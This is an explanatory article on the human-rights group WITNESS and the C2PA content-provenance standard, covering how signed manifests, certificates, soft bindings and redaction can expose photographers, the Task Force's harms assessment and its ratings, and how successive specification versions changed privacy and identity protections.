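# WITNESS, C2PA and privacy in content provenance

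## WITNESS, C2PA and how provenance data can identify someone

WITNESS is a human-rights organisation that helps people use video and other technology to document abuses. For more than three decades it has worked with activists, lawyers and citizen journalists, many of them in places where filming the police is dangerous. Sam Gregory, its executive director, has written or co-written much of its work on deepfakes and on ways of authenticating real footage. Since 2021 WITNESS has belonged to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body that publishes an open specification for recording a media file's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was made and edited. WITNESS wants these records to show how a photo or video was made without revealing who took it.

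C2PA is mainly a corporate and media project. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded it, according to C2PA's (2021) February announcement. C2PA's *Membership* page now lists eleven steering committee members: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the advertising group Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. Those seats are by invitation, according to C2PA (2025). WITNESS is a general member, one tier down, as are Canon, Huawei, Samsung and the Associated Press. Besides the specification, C2PA publishes non-normative documents (guidance that product makers need not follow) and runs a Conformance Program, which certifies products that meet its requirements.

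### One photo, from camera to viewer

Suppose a woman at a protest photographs a police officer beating someone, using a phone with C2PA support switched on. The phone first collects statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. In an example in C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a camera records information about itself, a thumbnail of the image and some cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from the file that no longer match if anyone alters it. C2PA (2025) explained in a technical paper that only two kinds of assertion are compulsory: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the hashes that bind the record to this exact file. Time and place are optional, but the record can include the metadata that cameras already write into files, which often contains GPS coordinates. So even without a name, the record may show that a particular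 model of phone was on a particular street at a particular minute.

Ordinary metadata can also identify someone, but anyone can edit it, so a photographer can always disown it. C2PA points out that once a photo's coordinates are in a signed record, a reader can attribute them to a definite source. Both a court and a police investigator looking for the photographer would value that.

The claim generator is the hardware or software (here, the phone's camera system) that assembles the assertions and has them signed with a private key. The resulting package is a manifest, known to the public as Content Credentials. The signature comes with a signing certificate, which ties it to a named holder. The certificate uses the X.509 format, which is also used to secure websites. Software that later verifies the photo checks whether the certificate's issuer is on the trust list, C2PA's list of trusted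 issuers.

In the current specification, the holder of a trusted certificate is a piece of hardware or software, so the certificate need not name the woman. How much it reveals depends on how many devices share it. If a manufacturer used one certificate for a whole product line, it would reveal little more than the brand. If each phone has its own, every photo from that phone carries the same certificate, and anyone who links one of those photos to her can link them all. The cryptographer Christian Paquin, who works on signatures that disclose less about the signer, observed in *Where are you from* (2025) that signing all images also creates difficulties for newsrooms that need to protect their journalists or sources.

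Signing can also leak information less visibly, through network requests. The claim generator normally contacts an online time-stamping service to prove when the signing took place, and C2PA also recommends fetching confirmation that the certificate has not been revoked. The companies that receive these requests could in principle log an internet address and a time. A phone can instead sign offline and obtain the time-stamp later, provided the certificate has not yet expired.

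Her name appears in the provenance data only if someone adds it. The core specification leaves out human identity, which C2PA's explainer for general readers attributes to respect for privacy. A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), covers identity in an optional extension. Its *Identity Assertion* specification lets a named person or organisation document their relationship to a file, independently of the claim generator, in a form that viewers can verify. A photo agency may well want this, but the woman at the protest almost certainly does not.

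She sends the picture to a human-rights group, where an editor blurs the faces of bystanders in a C2PA-enabled program. The program writes a new manifest, records the original picture as the "parent" of the new version, and keeps the earlier manifest in the history. Viewers can then see which edits the editor recorded, but the history may still hold the phone's location and a thumbnail in which every face is sharp. C2PA therefore permits redaction, which removes an assertion from an earlier manifest and notes the removal in the new one. C2PA's explainer describes a very similar case, in which an organisation redacts details of a human-rights defender before footage of police violence goes to court. Redaction protects people only if the editor knows what the old manifest contains and remembers to remove the identifying details.

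Then the group posts the photo. Many social platforms strip metadata and signatures when they distribute images, as Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* points out, and this removes the attached manifest too. That may protect the photographer. But C2PA considers stripping a defect and has designed a workaround called soft binding. A soft binding is an invisible watermark in the picture, or a fingerprint computed from it, that software can use to find a matching manifest in a manifest repository, a database where manifests are stored and looked up. If a repository holds a copy of her manifest, the record still exists after the manifest is stripped from the file, and a stranger who has only the image may be able to retrieve it.

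When someone views a picture, their software recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and the certificate, and displays the result, typically as an icon that opens to show the details. This step can also expose the viewer, because a repository lookup may reveal to the database's operator that they are interested in that picture. C2PA lists users' control over such "consumption data" among its privacy goals.

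### What a valid manifest proves

If every check succeeds, the viewer knows that the file matches its manifest and that the holder of a trusted certificate signed it, but not whether the officer was really beating anyone. C2PA says in its explainer that provenance information alone cannot establish that content is "true, accurate or factual". A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen. To detect photographs of screens, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* offers a separate check that the subject was three-dimensional. The location in a manifest is only as reliable as the GPS reading behind it, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* include one on how to prevent people from faking it.

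Most deceptive video needs none of these tricks. In a post on "authenticity infrastructure", WITNESS (2020) described a real recording of a person being burned alive that had circulated with false captions placing it in Ivory Coast, South Sudan, Kenya and Burma, inciting violence each time. A manifest could help here, mainly by recording when and where the video was filmed. Those assertions are also the most likely to lead someone to the person who filmed it, and no camera setting removes this conflict.

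*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short summary of a longer technical study, raises a different and more serious objection: the specifications themselves fall short of what a verifier needs. It advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures, and the first two are the uses that matter most to WITNESS. If the paper is right, a witness who accepts some risk of exposure in return for credibility may gain less of it than she expects.

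A missing manifest doesn't prove anything either. In mid-2026 the press-standards body IPTC examined 6,845 images from its web crawls and found manifests in 15 of them (0.22%), according to its *C2PA content credentials* page. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, but advises against assuming anything from their absence alone.

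### Why a human-rights group wanted this

WITNESS began working on provenance because powerful people were dismissing real footage of abuses as fake. At meetings it held in Brazil, South Africa and southeast Asia to prepare for deepfakes, journalists from mainstream outlets described the same treatment that activists had long received. In Syria, people on Twitter accused fifteen-year-old Muhammad Najem of lying about where he was. He responded by filming with Truepic's app, which records the time and place of capture, and used it for a 56-second appeal to the US president to send observers to Idlib. Al Jazeera and other large outlets then carried the video.

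Najem was filming himself, under his own name, for 25,000 followers, so a location stamp added comparatively little risk. For others the risk is high. WITNESS reported in the same 2020 post that people in Rio de Janeiro who filmed police violence had been hounded from their homes after someone identified them. WITNESS concluded that witnesses need tools to prove what they saw, and need to decide when, where and how to use them.

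WITNESS began working with the Guardian Project, a developer of open-source security software, in 2012, and late in 2013 the two released InformaCam. The app gathered metadata as the user filmed, tracked the integrity of the image and signed the file. Its successor, ProofMode, is much lighter. Its developers call it a "minimal reboot" of CameraV, an encrypted camera app. ProofMode runs in the background, adds the extra data to pictures from the phone's normal camera, and lets the user choose whether to share the proof. It records location only if the user has turned location services on, and a user who forgets the setting can't correct the mistake later.

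### The 2019 report

By 2019 technology companies and news organisations had taken up the idea, and a specialist's tool looked as if it might become a feature of every phone. Experts at a meeting on deepfakes that WITNESS convened in June 2018 had asked for research into what this would mean. WITNESS responded with *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), which Gabi Ivens, a Mozilla fellow at the organisation, wrote with Gregory. ("Ticks" are checkmarks.) They interviewed 21 people, including academics, entrepreneurs and practitioners, and reviewed seven capture tools, including Truepic, ProofMode and Tella, an Android app for documenting abuses under repressive governments. All seven gathered GPS location and available network signals at the moment of capture. Most also collected device details such as a unique ID number.

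Ivens and Gregory organised the results as fourteen dilemmas. To explain why these were urgent, they drew on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change, and that by the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched. Interviews of this kind can establish how the tools worked and what their makers and users feared, but not how often a signed photo has led anyone to the person who took it.

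Exclusion comes first on the list. If audiences learn to expect a verification tick, they may stop believing people who cannot produce one because their phone is old, their GPS signal is poor or being caught with the app would be dangerous. The report's example is Amber, a company whose software authenticated footage from American police body cameras. At a demonstration, an officer's video would be verified but a protester's would not. WITNESS calls this a ratchet effect, in which each new means of proof raises the standard for everybody, including those least able to meet it.

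A signature on a video might expose its maker to surveillance, much as a printed page can be traced to its printer. Many colour printers add a pattern of nearly invisible yellow dots that identifies the machine, and Ivens and Gregory count these dots among the clues that led investigators to Reality Winner, who leaked an American intelligence document in 2017. Tella provides more direct evidence, because its users in Yemen were so afraid of what the metadata would reveal that they turned it off altogether. Truepic chose not to collect a device fingerprint, since it added little to verification and might let someone trace the phone. It also let users withhold their location or blur it to the level of a city. These choices show that much of the danger depends on how a tool is designed. They protect people less well once a file reaches a social network, where details that are harmless on their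 own can identify someone when combined.

Fear of being traced also contributes to the third dilemma, chilled speech. People who distrust the tools may film less or keep what they film to themselves, and their opponents can then use the lack of verification against them. Law could make this much worse. Tanzania already required bloggers with large followings to register and pay about two million shillings in fees, which drove many offline, and WITNESS thought it easy to imagine a government similarly demanding authenticated media. A fourth dilemma is that viewers readily take the tick for an endorsement. YouTube had just redesigned its checkmark for that reason.

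### Into C2PA

Adobe, Twitter and the New York Times had started the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) to develop shared standards for tracking media. WITNESS presented its dilemmas at the CAI's launch in January 2020, then joined the working group. WITNESS's *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020) lists it as a co-author of the white paper the CAI published that August, along with Truepic, Microsoft, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and a Stanford research centre.

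The partners stressed different things. The CAI's director, Andy Parsons, introduced the paper as a way for creators to "securely attach their identity" to their work (Parsons, *CAI Achieves Milestone*, opening paragraph). WITNESS had argued three months earlier that no such system should treat a persistent real identity as essential to trust. An identity field can satisfy both as long as it stays optional.

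C2PA followed in February 2021, and the CAI later called the white paper "foundational" when it announced C2PA's first draft. *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025), WITNESS's own account of its role, says the organisation joined "from the outset". WITNESS was not one of the six founders, and when C2PA announced version 1.0 of the specification in January 2022, it counted WITNESS among the members that had joined since the launch. Still, WITNESS joined early enough to help write C2PA's Guiding Principles, and it pressed for a permanent group to study what might go wrong.

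That group is the Threats and Harms Task Force. Its work combines threat modelling, the search for security weaknesses in the specification, with harms modelling, a structured search for ways the technology could hurt people through its use, misuse or abuse, with possible remedies. WITNESS became co-chair and led the harms modelling. The claim that WITNESS campaigned for the Task Force comes only from WITNESS, but C2PA's harms document confirms its part in the work, crediting its work and consultation as a basis for rating the potential harms. By December 2021, the month version 1.0 came out, WITNESS (2021) was writing as co-chair and had made the harm assessment its main task there.

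## How WITNESS assessed the harms and whom it found at risk

The harm assessment that WITNESS led covers damage that C2PA could do even when it works as designed. For example, a police officer could read a valid manifest to work out who filmed him. A reviewer on the Shostack + Friends Blog, a site about threat modelling, called such harms threats "via the system".

The Task Force adapted Microsoft's Harms Modelling Framework and a human-rights due diligence procedure from BSR, a consultancy on responsible business. It rewrote Microsoft's categories to include human rights, privacy and security, and to fit people whom C2PA was especially likely to affect, such as citizen journalists and human-rights defenders.

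The Task Force first lists the technology's purposes, its users and the people it will affect who don't use it. It took its initial lists from the CAI and from Project Origin, a similar effort for news, then added other scenarios. Next, it uses a taxonomy of harms to identify how use, misuse or abuse could hurt people, and rates each harm it finds. Finally, it proposes remedies, which may be changes to the specification, advice to product makers, or action outside the technology, such as lobbying against a bad law. The Task Force expects to repeat the process as products appear and more people join the discussion.

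In 2021 there was little direct harm to observe because version 1.0 of the specification was not yet out, so the Task Force argued from precedent. C2PA pointed to journalists and human-rights defenders in Afghanistan who were deleting pictures of their faces from the internet. A manifest in a repository might remain after they did so. As a precedent for identifying people through combined data, the Task Force cited people who had used data from Grindr, a gay dating app, to unmask activists in places where the law punishes them. Apple's plan to scan photos on customers' phones for child abuse material was the precedent for the concern that governments or companies might use soft bindings to search private messages.

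### Whom the Task Force consulted

The ratings began with what C2PA calls "an internal process", in which the Task Force consulted experts within C2PA and relied on WITNESS's earlier research, chiefly *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*. Before version 1.0, the Task Force also held feedback sessions with outsiders who, according to WITNESS, came from different parts of the world and worked on civic media, human rights, misinformation, activism and digital rights. Neither organisation's account identifies the participants, gives their number or records which ratings they disputed, so readers cannot tell how much the sessions changed the assessment.

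WITNESS has published much more about four later workshops, which Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory present as regional consultations for the assessment. All four were mainly about deepfakes and other AI-generated media, with provenance as one of several possible responses.

More than 20 people from six African countries met in Nairobi in March 2023 (Vazquez Llorente, Castellanos and Agunwa, 2023). *Fortifying Community Truth in the Age of Generative AI and Synthetic Media* (Jackson and Castellanos, 2023) describes how participants ranked threats by sticking coloured markers on a wall. Elections and attacks on civil society tied for the highest score, at 39. The volume of synthetic media scored only 23, but someone had added a note that content creators could be tracked through their IP addresses, and had connected this with provenance. Participants split over the "liar's dividend", the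 ability of powerful people to dismiss real footage as fake. Six gave it high priority and seven low, partly because witnesses can often corroborate what happened. This result is awkward for WITNESS, whose interest in provenance began with the liar's dividend.

Participants in Nairobi, who were part of the community WITNESS was trying to protect, wanted open-source software light enough for older phones. One group, planning how to protect an election from false information, also proposed using GPS to pinpoint where media came from, which would mean collecting revealing data.

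More than 25 people from South America and Mexico met in Bogotá in August 2023 and asked for more places for the "global majority" in standards bodies. They also warned that governments could conduct surveillance with the same AI tools that activists use to analyse video. WITNESS (2023) concluded that watermarks and provenance must protect privacy and freedom of expression. More than 25 people from around Brazil attended a workshop in São Paulo in May 2024, according to WITNESS's *Fortifying the Truth in the Age of Synthetic Media* (2024). The participants expected Black and Indigenous communities, women and activists to suffer most from the misuse of synthetic media. They seemed to agree that disclosing how media was made is valuable, but reached no consensus on which technology to use.

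The largest meeting, with more than 40 people by WITNESS's count, took place in Bangkok that summer. In *Fortifying the Truth in the Age of Synthetic Media and Generative AI*, Boonpattanaporn (2024) recorded a participant's account of a gathering of the Baloch, an ethnic group in Pakistan. According to the participant, state agencies shut down the internet there and then circulated AI-doctored videos to deny that anyone was protesting. Signed footage might have helped to refute the videos, though nobody could have uploaded it until the connection returned. One group at the meeting role-played an activist who documents abuses anonymously in a repressive country. The group worried about poor connectivity, arrest while filming, and digital traces that would reveal who she was. Boonpattanaporn wrote that provenance tools remained inaccessible to many in the Global South and raised privacy concerns.

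### The ratings

The June 2024 list of remedies from C2PA (2024) contains 38 potential harms in four categories. Ten fall under denial of important services, which includes lost opportunities and income. Seventeen fall under infringement of human rights, nine under damage to society and democracy, and two under physical harm or emotional distress.

The table of ratings that C2PA (2024) published for the same version covers only 34 of them. It has no row for four harms connected with AI, one of which is that a generative AI tool might require users to sign in with personal details and then write those details into the credentials. The Task Force rated the other 34 for severity, scale (how many people the harm could reach), likelihood, frequency and disproportionate impact on vulnerable groups. These are some of the results:

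| Potential harm | Severity | Scale | Likelihood | Frequency | Impact on vulnerable groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer options for anonymity and pseudonymity | High | Moderate-high | High | Moderate-high | High |
| Laws that force journalists to register their identity | High | High | Moderate | High | High |
| "Implied falsehood" of media without credentials | High | High | High | High | High |
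| Exclusion through old devices or limited internet access | High | High | High | High | High |
| Unsupported languages | High | High | High | Low-moderate | High |
| Exclusion through cost, certificates or the trust list | Moderate | High | High | High | Moderate |
| Two-tier trust in news | High | High | High | High | High |

These ratings are the Task Force's judgements, made without counting incidents or stating a threshold at which a harm becomes High. They still indicate what worried the Task Force most. Seven harms are rated High on all five scales, and five of those concern people whose media has no credentials or who cannot easily get them. The other two are audiences' overconfidence in technical signals and the lack of any way to contest a wrong result. The exposure of people who do use the system is rated just below these seven.

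### An activist's location and a journalist's name

In C2PA's example for the first row, a human-rights activist accidentally includes a location in an assertion, and someone then targets her. In *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, a presentation to an internet research group on human rights, Castellanos Rivadeneira (2022) cited the well-known case of John McAfee, a software entrepreneur whose location leaked through a photo's metadata. He added that similar leaks recur in human-rights work.

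The same row also covers the slower method of combining data, in which an investigator might match a manifest with a reverse phone lookup, public records or a leaked database. The danger is greater where people must give biometric data to get a phone line, and C2PA cites a Mexican telecommunications reform as an example. An activist who checks a photo for a location before posting it still cannot know what other databases hold about her.

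The journalists' row concerns governments. Many countries have passed laws against "fake news", and some of these make journalists register their identity before they post on social media. A legislature could write Content Credentials into such a law and require a name in every manifest, even though the specification makes identity optional. A government might also search manifest repositories to find out who posted political speech, or demand the operators' records. The Task Force rated the likelihood Moderate but the frequency High, presumably because such a law may never pass but would affect every post if it did. WITNESS has since studied surveillance separately in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*.

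### Media without credentials

An "implied falsehood" occurs when viewers discredit real footage because it has no credentials. WITNESS put this form of exclusion first in its 2019 list of dilemmas. It can happen without a hostile government or a leak. C2PA counts among the victims both people who cannot use C2PA-enabled devices and those who prefer not to.

This mistake is understandable. Suppose that 90% of genuine news pictures carried credentials and no fakes did. Then all fakes but only one in ten genuine pictures would lack credentials, so a viewer who knew nothing else about a picture without them would be right to divide the odds that it was genuine by ten. The inference fails if the photographer's phone cannot sign pictures, because her picture would lack credentials whether it was genuine or not. Their absence is then no evidence either way, but few viewers will know which phone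 she had.

At present, a picture's lack of credentials is almost no evidence that it is fake. If 0.2% of genuine pictures carried credentials, close to the share that the IPTC found in its web crawls, their absence would lower the odds that a picture is genuine by only 0.2%. This makes the High rating for likelihood harder to defend, because the Task Force's original ratings assumed an early stage at which only a few large companies had adopted C2PA. The danger grows with adoption. As more cameras sign their pictures, the inference from missing credentials becomes more accurate on average and more unfair to people whose genuine pictures lack them.

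WITNESS expects some people to remain excluded. Castellanos (2025), in *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide*, argued that a significant share of online content will always lack traceable provenance, and that societies should prepare for a lasting divide. He saw provenance as one of several markers of authenticity, alongside fact-checking, forensic analysis and a person's own experience, so neither its presence nor its absence should decide whether content is authentic. He wanted more media literacy "at all levels of society" and new methods for courts, which will have to judge evidence with and without provenance.

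Disbelief can lead to exposure, for example in court. C2PA warns that judges and jurors who grow used to forensic proof may ask witnesses more often to verify or corroborate their footage. A witness who left her name and location out of a manifest might then have to appear in person or see the court discount her video. The same pressure could apply outside court, since anyone who needs to be believed has a reason to turn on more of the assertions.

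### How people in the Global South could be left out

The assessment traces exclusion to several obstacles, most of them unrelated to how well C2PA's cryptography works. The simplest is not having a suitable phone. C2PA advises product makers to support older devices, but makers may still restrict a feature to new models or recent operating systems. A speaker in Nairobi put mobile penetration in Africa at 46% in 2021, with smartphones making up 46% of that. If those figures are right, about four in five people there had no smartphone.

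Limited internet access affects viewers as well as photographers. Free Basics, a programme that C2PA cites, gives people free access to a small set of websites, while everything else uses up paid data. If a site for checking credentials is outside that set, users have to pay to view them. Participants in São Paulo described a similar arrangement, in which "zero-rating" (exempting an app from data charges) had helped make WhatsApp one of Brazil's main channels for news and for falsehoods. Closed networks often strip metadata, as Jackson and Castellanos noted, and people who rely on such an app may be the least able to pay for the data needed to find a photo's missing manifest.

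Language can have the same effect. The Task Force expected companies to neglect languages spoken in less profitable markets. It cited Myanmar as a precedent. Many people there kept using Zawgyi, a typeface that encodes Burmese characters in its own way, instead of the international standard, Unicode, and this caused technical problems for companies that supplied apps there. Software for viewing credentials could run into the same problem, leaving some viewers unable to read its warnings.

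C2PA also expects that claim generators will not run in pirated software. An editor at a small paper who uses an unlicensed photo program could still crop and caption a picture, but could not sign the result. The 2021 assessment also cited the exclusion of creators who lack a suitable X.509 certificate, and Castellanos Rivadeneira noted that certificates were expensive and technically difficult to obtain. Since version 2.0, the makers of claim generators must satisfy the trust list, so a community outlet that wants its own tool faces a higher barrier than before.

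Even an outlet that overcomes this barrier may gain little, because C2PA's trust model depends on viewers already knowing and trusting the signer. Castellanos Rivadeneira used the example of "La Sandía", an unknown publication whose signature would mean nothing to most readers. The BBC's signature, by contrast, lets readers extend their existing trust in the BBC to a particular file.

These obstacles create what the Task Force calls a two-tier system of trust. Large news organisations can afford compatible cameras, software and training, so their work carries credentials. Community outlets and citizen journalists publish without credentials, so audiences, platforms and governments can more easily dismiss their reporting. The gap could widen if picture buyers paid more for credentialed images or social platforms ranked them higher.

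A version of this divide already exists. In October 2020 Nigerian security forces opened fire on people protesting against police brutality at the Lekki Toll Gate in Lagos, and the musician DJ Switch streamed the attack live on Instagram. The information minister accused her of spreading fake news. Hamilton and Okeowo (2025) recount in *Digital Evidence* that many activists felt vindicated only when CNN corroborated their footage a month later. Okeowo works for WITNESS, and the two argue that the skills and standing needed to verify video are concentrated in a few wealthy institutions. But the minister was still calling the shootings a "phantom massacre" a year later, so access to credentials would not necessarily have ended the denials. Hamilton and Okeowo add that what communities most often lack is basic skills, such as reverse image searching.

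### How much the ratings can tell

Arguing from precedent works well for harms that resemble past ones. It led the Task Force to consider people who would never use C2PA, whom an engineer checking the specification for flaws might easily have missed. It works much less well for estimating how common a harm will be, because that depended on products and laws that did not yet exist. C2PA acknowledged this in 2021, writing that the severity and likelihood of harms would probably change, and become clearer, once companies built the specifications into products.

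For all 34 harms, the five ratings in the June 2024 table are identical to those of December 2021. Between the two versions, C2PA moved to version 2.0 and WITNESS held the workshops in Nairobi, Bogotá and São Paulo. The Bangkok meeting came too late for the 2024 version. The Task Force may have reviewed every rating and found no reason to change it, but C2PA has not published its reasoning for the ratings. The 2024 list did add the four AI-related harms and change some of the wording.

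The table also gives each harm a single rating for all countries, though accidentally revealing a location is a nuisance to a wedding photographer in Denmark and may be fatal to someone filming soldiers. It has a column for vulnerable groups but doesn't specify who belongs to them or how much worse off they are. It also doesn't measure what people would lose by leaving data out, so it offers no way to decide when recording a location is worth the risk. Hamilton and Okeowo describe how Rohingya archivists tried to catalogue videos of atrocities by the Myanmar military, which had razed or bulldozed some of the villages and built over others. Even people born in these villages could not always find them on a digital map, so the archivists had to send others to the sites to collect coordinates. Recording the location at the time of filming would have spared them much of that work.

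A further weakness is that WITNESS supplied much of the research behind the ratings, led the assessment, organised the later workshops and wrote the main account of the process. Its involvement brought in experience that C2PA's corporate members lacked, but it also means that the evidence, the judgement and the evaluation share a source. C2PA acknowledges the "limitations and biases" of its members and gives them as a reason for seeking outside comment.

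It is even harder to establish whether the assessment has affected the technology. According to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, products could override some of C2PA's privacy guidance and mechanisms, however well the Task Force had identified the danger. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory wrote in 2025 that it is uncertain how much such assessments influence technical outcomes, and that it was too early to tell whether C2PA would prioritize the harms and remedies when these conflicted with commercial pressures or the preferences of product makers.

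## What the specification adopted and what later versions changed

C2PA wrote its Guiding Principles, with help from WITNESS, before it developed the specification. Under these principles, the specification may let people identify themselves when they make a statement about a file, but must not require them to. Product makers must be able to support C2PA on cheaper and older phones, in developing regions as well as rich ones. Reviewers must look for ways the specification could threaten human rights or put vulnerable groups at particular risk. The intended users include human-rights defenders and journalists in high-risk places.

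C2PA uses "must", "should" and "may" as internet standards do. "Must" marks an absolute requirement, "should" a recommendation that people need a good reason to ignore, and "may" a free choice. But the principles guide C2PA's own specifications and designs, so even a "must" binds a phone maker only if C2PA turns it into a rule for products.

C2PA's principles gave WITNESS a standard to hold the companies to. In his 2022 presentation, Castellanos Rivadeneira highlighted the principles on privacy, global access, cost and misuse, then discussed weak points in the design, including the price of certificates and the searches that soft bindings make possible. An objection to the price of a certificate is stronger when C2PA has promised to consider users everywhere. The Task Force made a similar argument in its December 2021 list of remedies. For most of the privacy harms, C2PA recommended "parallel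 compliance mechanisms" to make products follow the principles.

### Rules, options and advice

Some of C2PA's safeguards are rules in the specification, some are optional features, and others are only recommendations.

| Safeguard | Force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of redaction | Binding rule | Software must record each removal in the new manifest |
| Protected assertions | Binding rule | Software may not redact the list of actions or the hashes that tie the manifest to the file |
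| Limit on soft bindings | Binding rule | A watermark or fingerprint cannot replace those hashes |
| Redaction | Optional feature | An editor may remove other assertions from an earlier manifest |
| Soft bindings and remote storage | Optional features | Product makers may leave out either or both |
| Opt-in, preview and consent | Guidance | Products should let creators choose to take part and see what they are about to sign |
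| Control over repositories | Guidance | Creators should be able to delete manifests and decide whether others can search for them |

The mandatory rules in the table mainly protect the record's integrity, while most protections for the photographer are optional or advisory.

C2PA designed the specification for "global, opt-in, adoption", so no company has to use it, but that doesn't guarantee that the woman photographing the police will have a choice. The Task Force acknowledged in 2021 that some products might require their users to generate manifests. Her choice depends on whether the phone maker follows the guidance. Consent went from something tools "must" obtain under the Guiding Principles to something the guidance only recommends.

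C2PA defends non-normative guidance by saying that many requirements differ between organisations or workflows. This is reasonable for screen design, since a newsroom's editing system and a phone camera need different previews, but less persuasive for consent. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory nevertheless count the use of guidance documents among the five lessons of WITNESS's work in C2PA.

### What redaction leaves behind

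To redact the phone's location, the editor's software either deletes the assertion or replaces its contents with zeros. It then adds a reference to the redacted assertion, including its label, so readers can see what kind of information was removed. C2PA wants people and software to be able to judge whether a removal was acceptable. The woman's location is hidden, but a suspicious official can tell that someone removed metadata.

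Redaction is also crude, because an editor can remove a signed assertion but cannot modify it, for example by reducing exact coordinates to the name of a city. Version 2.1 of the specification gives an example photograph whose camera details and GPS location are in a single metadata assertion. An editor who removed the location would also remove the camera details, which are part of the evidence that the picture is genuine.

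Redaction can also make validation fail, even when the editor has followed the rules, because each manifest refers to the earlier ones it builds on and validators check that those have not changed. Version 2.1 introduced a new kind of reference that lets software verify the earlier manifest by its signature, which redaction leaves intact. But if older software has already added a reference to the photo in one of the earlier formats, redacting the manifest it refers to will still make validation fail. The group would then have to choose between protecting the woman and keeping a history that validates.

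The most serious limit is that redaction changes only the copy of the manifest that travels with the edited file. Suppose the phone had also sent the original manifest to a repository, along with a fingerprint of the picture. After the group publishes its redacted version, a police investigator could compute a fingerprint from the published image, search the repository and find the original manifest, with the location still in it. The repository would have to allow the search, and the fingerprint would have to still match after the faces were blurred. It often might, because fingerprints are meant to match near duplicates.

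The Task Force warned of this danger in 2021. In response, it cited the rules that soft bindings are not required and cannot replace the hashes, but neither rule prevents the search. It also advised telling creators about the trade-off and having a person confirm each match. In the lookup that Castellanos Rivadeneira illustrated, the user confirms a match by looking at a stored thumbnail, so checking for false matches could show the investigator the unblurred faces.

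Deleting the repository's copy would solve the problem, and C2PA recommends that repositories let creators redact or remove stored manifests. It also advises against storing manifests on blockchains, where deletion may be impossible, though the specification does not forbid it. In May 2025, alongside version 2.2, C2PA published a standard interface for finding manifests through soft bindings, which made searching easier to build into products. The Guiding Principles call for sensitive data to be removed permanently, but redacting a file does not achieve this while another copy remains searchable.

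### From people to devices

In version 1.3, from April 2023, a signer could be a person, an organisation, a device or software. C2PA noted that the identity behind a signature could be "a pseudonym, completely anonymous", or could belong to a service or trusted device. C2PA removed this sentence in version 2.0, released in January 2024. In its version history, it called the release "a significant departure" and wrote that actors could now only be hardware or software.

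C2PA removed the fields that named people in the list of actions and in the metadata about assertions. It also dropped W3C Verifiable Credentials, a web standard for digital statements about a person, such as proof of membership in a press association. The Task Force then revised its remedies. These are the main changes between the two lists that bear on privacy and access:

| Subject | December 2021 (version 1.0) | June 2024 (version 2.0) |
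|---|---|---|
| Anonymity and pseudonymity | Anonymous or pseudonymous signing, redaction and W3C credentials | No "explicit" personal information in "controlled assertions" |
| People without a suitable certificate | Self-signed certificates | Remedy removed; the list warns that niche tools may struggle to join the trust list |
| Community and independent media | Open standards and self-signed certificates | Open standards, but tools must be on a trust list |
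| Languages | Localisation planned after version 1.0 | Localisation of assertions possible since version 1.3 |
| Older devices | Guidance on simple products "to be developed" | Still "to be developed" |

The change in the anonymity row helps someone who wants no name in the record. A pseudonym still requires a certificate, and every photo signed under it adds to a trail that might eventually lead to her. When the phone is the signer, she needs no personal certificate.

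The new protection covers only "controlled assertions", which appears to mean those whose contents C2PA itself defines. Other organisations can define their own, and the Creator Assertions Working Group approved version 1.0 of its identity assertion in September 2024, eight months after C2PA removed the identification of people from the core specification. The ban also covers only "explicit" personal information, so a camera can still record coordinates, as it does in the version 2.1 example.

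The June 2024 list is also inconsistent. The Task Force no longer mentions anonymous signing under the anonymity harm. But it still offers anonymous signing and W3C credentials as remedies for records that are never deleted and for governments that force AI companies to certify their models, even though version 2.0 had removed the credentials five months earlier. The harm about certifying AI models was new in 2024, so the Task Force probably copied the old wording.

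### The trust list and small media

The holder of a self-signed certificate creates it without an outside issuer. Under version 1.0, a community newspaper could make its own at no cost, and readers who knew the newspaper could save the certificate in a private "address book" of trusted signers. C2PA did not then prescribe any list of certificates or issuers. It now maintains such a list and requires all validators to recognise it. Validators can add other issuers, so a small newspaper's own tool could still gain recognition, but its makers might have to persuade each software company separately.

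Version 1.3 accepted a certificate for signing documents as one of its defaults, but since version 2.2, the trust list has covered only certificates issued specifically for signing C2PA claims.

WITNESS had concerns that weighed both for and against this change. In 2022, Castellanos Rivadeneira worried about the cost of certificates, the lack of guidance on maintaining trust lists, and the risk of misleading certificates, such as one for a signer calling itself "BBC_LA", which readers might take for the BBC. A central list makes such impersonation harder. It also helps a citizen journalist who owns a phone with built-in signing, because the manufacturer obtains the certificate for her. But it disadvantages people who build small, open-source tools for communities that the large manufacturers serve badly.

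### Creators' control over their data

C2PA has also changed what it promises creators. In the scope statements of versions 1.3 and 2.0, C2PA wrote that creators and publishers "always have control over whether provenance data is included" and over which pieces of data are included. From version 2.1, released in September 2024, it wrote instead that implementers are "strongly encouraged" to let creators and publishers control whether "certain provenance data" is included. The wording is the same in version 2.3, from December 2025, the latest version C2PA had announced by late August 2026.

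The new sentence is weaker because it turns a promise about creators into advice to companies, and the advice covers only "certain" data. "Strongly encouraged" isn't one of C2PA's defined keywords, so it has less force than a formal "should". C2PA also changed its stated privacy goal. In version 1.3, the goal covered control over identity, data about what people view, and information in the provenance record. C2PA dropped identity from the list in version 2.0, which makes sense if the core no longer handles it.

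A defender of C2PA could reply that the old promise was never true, since it appeared in an introduction and no rule required camera makers to offer a switch for every assertion. The new wording is more accurate. But it only acknowledges that users' control depends on product makers, and does not require them to provide the "user-control on privacy on multiple levels" that WITNESS asked for in 2021.

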